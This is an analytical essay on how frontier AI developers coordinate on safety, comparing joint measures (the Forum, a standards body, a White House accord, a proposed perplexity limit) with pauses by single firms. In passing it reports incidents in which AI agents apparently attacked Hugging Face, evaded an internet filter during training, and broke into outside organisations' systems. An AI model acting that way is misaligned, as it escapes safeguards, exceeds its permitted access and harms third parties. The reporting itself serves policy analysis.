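Nobody appears to have measured how long antitrust law has delayed a joint AI safety measure. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal uncertainty discourages companies even from cooperation that courts would uphold. His most specific example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only ones already released. He writes that this was "potentially" because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators. They could equally have wanted to protect trade secrets, and he cites no statement from either company that shows which reason applied.

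The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that also responded to the inquiry, argues that the main harm is that companies narrow, delay or never begin projects. Such harm would leave little public evidence, but there would be equally little if the companies had no such projects in mind. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing a proposal that its lawyers had stopped, with the dates.

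The evidence of what companies did without the guidelines is clearer. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, three months after the withdrawal, and the joint tests followed that year. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against Chinese attempts to copy their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on that project, but he warned against unlawful collaboration and said he was open to "creative solutions" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Legal uncertainty may have narrowed or delayed these projects, but it did not prevent them.

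### Is antitrust an excuse?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three companies had already been working together for several weeks. Both statements can be right, because Lehane was speaking of safety in general, while Amodei meant the steps that would slow development most.

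Most antitrust officials side with Lehane on ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who led the division in September 2026, also suggested that the existing rules were adequate. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for joint work than the argument over a waiver implies. Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for a developer that fails to share accident reports or agree on a test, and it does not excuse neglecting a safeguard that the developer could adopt alone.

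Companies can face a lawsuit within days of discussing a joint slowdown. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Filing a complaint doesn't show that the companies broke the law.

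The companies' behaviour somewhat supports the view that antitrust is an excuse. The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration in advance and tell the firms how it is likely to respond. Yet on 17 September, Woodward said that none of the frontier developers had asked to meet his office about the issue, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If only the law had been holding up a finished plan, the company would have had good reason to ask. Anthropic had called for clearer guidance as early as 2024, but in a submission to a different agency. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

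Asking for permission is also risky. The plaintiffs argue that by requesting a waiver, the companies showed they knew their conduct might be illegal. The complaint came a day after Woodward's remark, so it can't explain the earlier silence, though a cautious lawyer might have foreseen the argument.

Even an antitrust waiver might not produce a pause. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to stop large training runs for six months, none did. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident that its rivals would follow. Antitrust law makes this problem harder to solve because firms cannot safely sign a binding agreement. With a waiver, they would still need to agree on terms and check that everyone had stopped.

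Some critics think the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way to protect the leading companies from new competitors. A pause that bound only the leaders would instead give everyone else time to catch up. Ferguson's worry is more convincing if the leaders also help write rules that newcomers must obey, because the leaders could then slow their rivals as well as themselves.

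## Frontier AI companies deciding together and alone, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI developers were cooperating on safety long before they asked about an antitrust exemption. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Two months later, Anthropic published its own safety policy without waiting for the other three. The companies have acted both jointly and separately ever since. None of them has the power over its rivals that Apple had over certificate issuers, so a developer that acts alone relies on others choosing to copy it.

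### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. To become a member, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership*, it must also publicly acknowledge that these models create risks for public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for measuring and reducing those risks. It has to support safety research, including outside evaluations, and have an internal review process that can delay or suspend a model's release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

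These conditions probably constrain a company more than anything else the Forum does, but the company still makes the main decision. The Forum requires a review that could stop a release, but it does not specify any result that must stop one.

The Frontier Model Forum has published accounts of its governance and membership, but they don't include the number of votes its operating board needs to make a decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a single member could block a report.

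| Date | Output | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Brief on what a company's safety framework should contain | Advice only |
| March 2025 | Agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities | Members signed it, but it doesn't restrict what they build or release |
| April to June 2025 | Technical reports on testing capabilities, setting risk thresholds and choosing safeguards | Advice only |

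The information-sharing agreement came 20 months after the Forum's founding. That is slow for a measure that should benefit every member, although the Forum spent part of that time hiring staff and admitting two new members.

The brief on safety frameworks appeared 14 months after Anthropic published the first such framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out levels of danger, loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if the safeguards were not ready, it would stop training more capable models until they were. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By late 2024, the Forum could compare several working examples, which it could not have done in its first months.

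Within eight months, two rivals had followed Anthropic and published frameworks without any joint decision. The other three members of the Forum, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs only in February 2025, just before the deadline they had jointly accepted in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul summit may have hurried Google DeepMind too, since its framework came out four days before it began.

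### The planned standards authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need a lot of computing power and expert staff (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

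The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered one and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan reports that the draft lacked support inside the administration, which is compatible with outside pressure. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. Federal backing could have given the body power over companies that refused to join, but it also required the agreement of the White House, which had other companies to listen to.

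By late September, the three were planning to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026)). The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises.

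The working group had not settled several basic matters:

- **Testing.** The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models. Some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add more tests, but they had not decided whether the authority would run them.
- **Scope.** The group did not expect to include Meta, or many developers of open models (which anyone can download), in the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models passed a capability threshold, which the authority itself would set.
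- **Membership and enforcement.** The group had not fixed the terms on which other companies could join, and the companies had not explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

The group had made more progress on candidates for the leading posts. It had discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and former AI and science advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden, but had not yet approached everyone on the list.

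The Information described only a plan for the authority, and the companies were still discussing its functions, so claims that it has launched appear to be premature. If the founders keep to their timetable, the authority will launch five to eight months after Hassabis's proposal. That would be a normal pace for convening a standards body, since ISO's rules allow almost nine months for a new committee to hold its first meeting. After launching, the authority would still have to write its first standard.

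Later decisions could come faster if members had to obey new rules without agreeing to each one, as FINRA's members do. But US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an AI developer that disliked a decision by the planned authority could apparently leave and stay in business.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a two-page safety accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the accord created no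 new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Four of the signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The other two, Nvidia and xAI, were not on the Forum's membership list. Amazon and Microsoft were on the list but did not sign the accord. The two groups together include eight companies.

Zuckerberg and Huang signed, although they had opposed the earlier plan for federal oversight. They may have found the accord easier to accept because each company chooses and pays its own auditor and no federal body judges the result. But Trump didn't want new rules either, so the text might have been just as weak if only the three founders of the planned authority had signed it.

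The White House then set up a task force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to carry out the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It also started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would run out in mid-February 2027.

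On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| Step | Deadline | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | 124 |
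| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (a goal) | 124 |

The companies took 65 days to agree on these dates and left themselves 28 days to meet the first. They can probably meet it, because hiring an auditor and announcing a process don't require them to change a model. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, so their first task may be to comment on drafts. If each company writes its own minimum standards, the accord will share the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds.

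Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, so its deadlines can't be enforced either. They do make failure easier to see, because on 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more demanding proposal. He suggested that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. One example he gave of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes down before it answers.

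The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)/N.

A lower number means better predictions. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures with the proposal, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives several of them. OpenAI measured them on its internal code, which it had kept out of its training data. The last column converts each figure into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

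| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

A small improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do. This is a reason to set a limit in advance, but it also makes the right limit hard to choose. OpenAI has one example of mathematical ability appearing near 0.76, but another important ability could appear before 0.70.

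Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different data, and a model that reasons at length before answering can become more capable without a lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If so, a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. A workable limit would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentioned, and companies would have to agree on those too.

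Companies that split text into different tokens can't compare log-perplexity directly. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte as an alternative:

bits per byte = log-perplexity/(average bytes per token × ln 2).

If two models both have a loss of 0.8 nats per token, but one uses tokens averaging 4 bytes and the other tokens averaging 5, their losses are 0.29 and 0.23 bits per byte, so the second model's loss on the same text is about a fifth lower. The companies would also need a shared set of texts that none of them had trained on, and someone to keep it secret.

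### How rivals replied

Microsoft supported the proposal and published a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This was easy because Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data. Microsoft also promised to keep sharing its progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). It clearly followed OpenAI's lead, but only on disclosure. In the statement that thezvi reproduces, Suleyman does not accept any particular limit.

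At Meta, Alexandr Wang expressed a similar worry, warning that humanity might not keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without restriction. He called for urgent progress on safety (Asianet Newsable) but did not agree to the plan. Anthropic had more trouble replying because it had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. thezvi argues that American securities law made it risky for Anthropic to publish new technical figures during that time. A company can therefore face legal delays even when it doesn't need a rival's consent.

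IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it. Firms are most likely to hold out over these terms. With a limit of 0.70, for example, Microsoft's model would have 0.12 left to go, while OpenAI, which had already reached 0.76, would have at most 0.06. OpenAI would have to stop first, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. A company whose strength is teaching models to reason after pre-training would also prefer a perplexity limit to one based on what models can do.

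OpenAI published its measurements on the day it proposed the limit, because publication needed only its own approval. By early December, two weeks later, no rival appeared to have agreed to the limit, though that is too soon to call the proposal a failure.

### Pauses and pledges by single companies

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 followed an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI reported finding on 20 July that a group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack the week before. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

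OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that, on 20 September, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, it had paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Its disclosure about government websites came at the same time, and other reports treat that as the reason for the pause. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it would decide alone.

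On 23 July, Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, which test how well its models can attack computer systems. A week later, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and it later reported a fourth case. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

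A firm deciding alone can still be slow to act, because its executives can stop a test within hours of learning that something is wrong but may not learn of it for months. Anthropic's halt came 84 to 113 days after the first breach, depending on when in April the breach occurred. If companies had been required to report incidents to one another, they might have checked their own tests sooner. The Forum's information-sharing agreement was one possible channel for such reports.

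On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, but the other two require partners. Within days, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. By 16 October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said that the company had brought evaluators in and let them review its data (The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*). He also welcomed a statement by Elon Musk that SpaceX might do the same.

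### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also drop a safeguard quickly. In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. It narrowed that promise 29 months later, in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

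Anthropic's reason was that if a company without a clear lead stops, its rivals continue, and the most capable models may then come from firms that take less care. The new policy replaced the unconditional promise with more disclosure, including published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. But a company most needs a binding promise when rivals are close behind, and the new version exempts that situation.

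No other company had to approve the change. If Anthropic had made the original promise in a contract with its rivals, it would have needed their consent to weaken the promise, although a court might have refused to enforce such a contract for antitrust reasons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic's example in 2023 and 2024, and any developer that voluntarily follows a leader in making a promise can also follow it in weakening one.

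Anthropic still paused some of its work five months after dropping the promise, so it may simply prefer to decide case by case. Its public position is also narrower than Amodei's essay might suggest. In the prospectus for its share sale, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic says that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Comparing the dates

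The next table lists the main decisions. Each count starts from an event that prompted the decision or first made the idea public, and several decisions had more than one cause.

| Trigger | Decision | Days between | Firms bound | Can one firm undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decided by one firm** | | | | |
| Claude models breach outside systems, from April 2026 | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations, 23 July | 84 to 113 | 1 | Yes |
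| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | OpenAI announces its first training pause, 18 August | 29 | 1 | Yes |
| Anthropic commits to evaluators inside the company, 12 September | OpenAI promises to match it | A few | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI agent evades an internet filter, 20 September | OpenAI's second pause, by 25 September | 5 at most | 1 | Yes |
| Competition, with no single starting date | Anthropic drops its unconditional pause promise, 24 February 2026 | Not measurable | 1 | Yes |
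| **Decided jointly** | | | | |
| Founding of the Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | About 600 | 6 | Probably, by leaving |
| Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards authority, planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | About 150 or more | 3 planned | Not settled |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | White House accord, 29 September | 71 | 6, but not legally | Yes |
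| White House accord, 29 September | First deadlines, 3 December | 65 | 6, but not legally | Yes |
| Pachocki's proposal, 22 November | No common limit by early December | Undecided | 0 | Not applicable |

Firms deciding alone were generally faster, but several of their decisions were temporary halts, while the joint decisions were meant to last. Even a company acting alone would need more than five days to set up a permanent system of audits.

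Outside evaluation offers a closer comparison. Anthropic had evaluators in place at most 34 days after committing to it, while the accord gave six companies 93 days from signing to hire auditors. Anthropic took about two months less than the accord allowed, though it may have begun preparing before it published the commitment. The accord's deadline also applied to Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had not made the same promise. The accord's auditors may have less access than Anthropic gave its evaluators, since their task is to check whether a company's controls work.

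The Hugging Face attack also led to both a decision by one company and a joint one. OpenAI announced its pause 29 days after tracing the attack to its own agents, and the accord followed 42 days later. But the first controls under the accord are not due until 31 December, 164 days after OpenAI's discovery and long after its two-week pause ended. If the accord's controls work, they will last longer than the pause, but any signatory can drop them without legal consequences. These joint decisions took longer than the ones companies made alone, but were not much harder to reverse.

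Outside pressure sped up both the joint decisions and the ones companies made alone. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and reporters and officials were asking about it. The White House told the three largest developers to agree on standards, and later brought six companies together to sign the accord and set its deadlines. California sued OpenAI over safety a week before Pachocki made his proposal. None of these dates shows how fast the companies would have moved without that pressure.

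The list of single-firm decisions is also incomplete in a way that favours single firms. A company that pauses usually announces it, while one that considers a pause and rejects it has no reason to tell anybody. Talks between several companies are more likely to leak, as the plan for the standards authority did, so the public hears about joint decisions before they are finished.

### What a lone pause can delay

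A pause stops a company's own systems from causing harm while engineers repair them, even if its rivals don't pause. OpenAI's agents couldn't attack another website from a training run that OpenAI had stopped. But if six developers ran equally risky experiments, a pause by one would remove only a sixth of the danger.

A pause can also delay the arrival of a dangerous capability, to give researchers and governments time to prepare. Here the rivals matter much more. Suppose the leading developer is g weeks ahead of the second and pauses for p weeks. The second will overtake it if the pause lasts longer than the lead, so the capability arrives later by

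min(p, g) weeks.

A pause by every developer delays the capability by p, but a pause by only the second developer causes no delay, because the leader still reaches the capability on the original date. The table is based on a lead of eight weeks and rivals that keep working at the same pace.

| Who pauses | Delay from a 2-week pause | Delay from a 26-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leader only | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
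| Second developer only | None | None |
| All developers | 2 weeks | 26 weeks |

In a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August, a leading company can achieve as much alone as the whole industry could together. It loses part of its lead but doesn't have to wait for other companies to agree. An agreement becomes necessary when the pause is long or the company's lead is small.

This also explains why Anthropic made its promise depend on having a significant lead. Without one, its pause would hardly delay the most capable models unless other companies paused too. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within days, and a well-publicised pause might put similar pressure on rivals. But evaluators burden a company much less than months without a new model would, so his response is weak evidence that rivals would also stop training.

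### Fast action or protection for the founders

Supporters of an industry-led authority can point out that the government-led alternative had already stalled. While the government was still divided, the three companies could fund a body and staff it with people who understand the newest models. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, told a panel in October that governments were badly placed to oversee such a fast-changing industry. She favoured industry self-regulation, but also wanted society and the governments of the main AI countries involved. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the companies' voluntary agreement with the White House as largely positive, but notes unanswered questions.

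Three founders should also agree faster than an industry-wide committee. They have similar products and had all said they wanted common standards. They could settle the first tests and reporting forms, then invite others to join, as the founders of USB and Bluetooth did.

Critics think this speed would come from excluding people with good reasons to object. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it too has a commercial interest in who writes the rules. Some people in the industry without such a stake may share his concern that new standards could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

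The cost of evaluation could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Suppose testing and auditing a new model costs $20 million. That would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A high capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but not one that released a very capable open model. The founders would control that threshold unless they gave outsiders a vote on it.

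The planned first round reduces this worry for now, because Meta and many open-model developers would not have to be evaluated. But it also makes the early standards less complete, and these companies might later have to follow rules written without them. Bringing them in now would give the founders broader support but probably lengthen the negotiation. Zuckerberg's opposition to federal oversight suggests Meta would be one of the harder members to satisfy.

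An industry body could also treat its founders leniently, since they would pay for it and its first tests would cover mainly their own models. The search for leaders shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to these companies. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advised CAISI but also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Another, Beth Barnes, runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Such people could resist pressure from a founder more easily if they had fixed terms and the founders could not dismiss them over an unwelcome result.

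Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Even Clark, whose company would help found the authority, told the IMF panel that safety testing should not be completely voluntary.

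The founders could answer much of this criticism through the authority's rules. They could let outsiders vote on the capability threshold, publish every test result, including their own, and give independent directors the final decision on penalties. Giving directors that decision would also make the authority faster, because no founder could hold up a decision about its own model. But each founder would have to accept in advance that people it did not control might delay its next release. The companies had not announced any such rule by early December.
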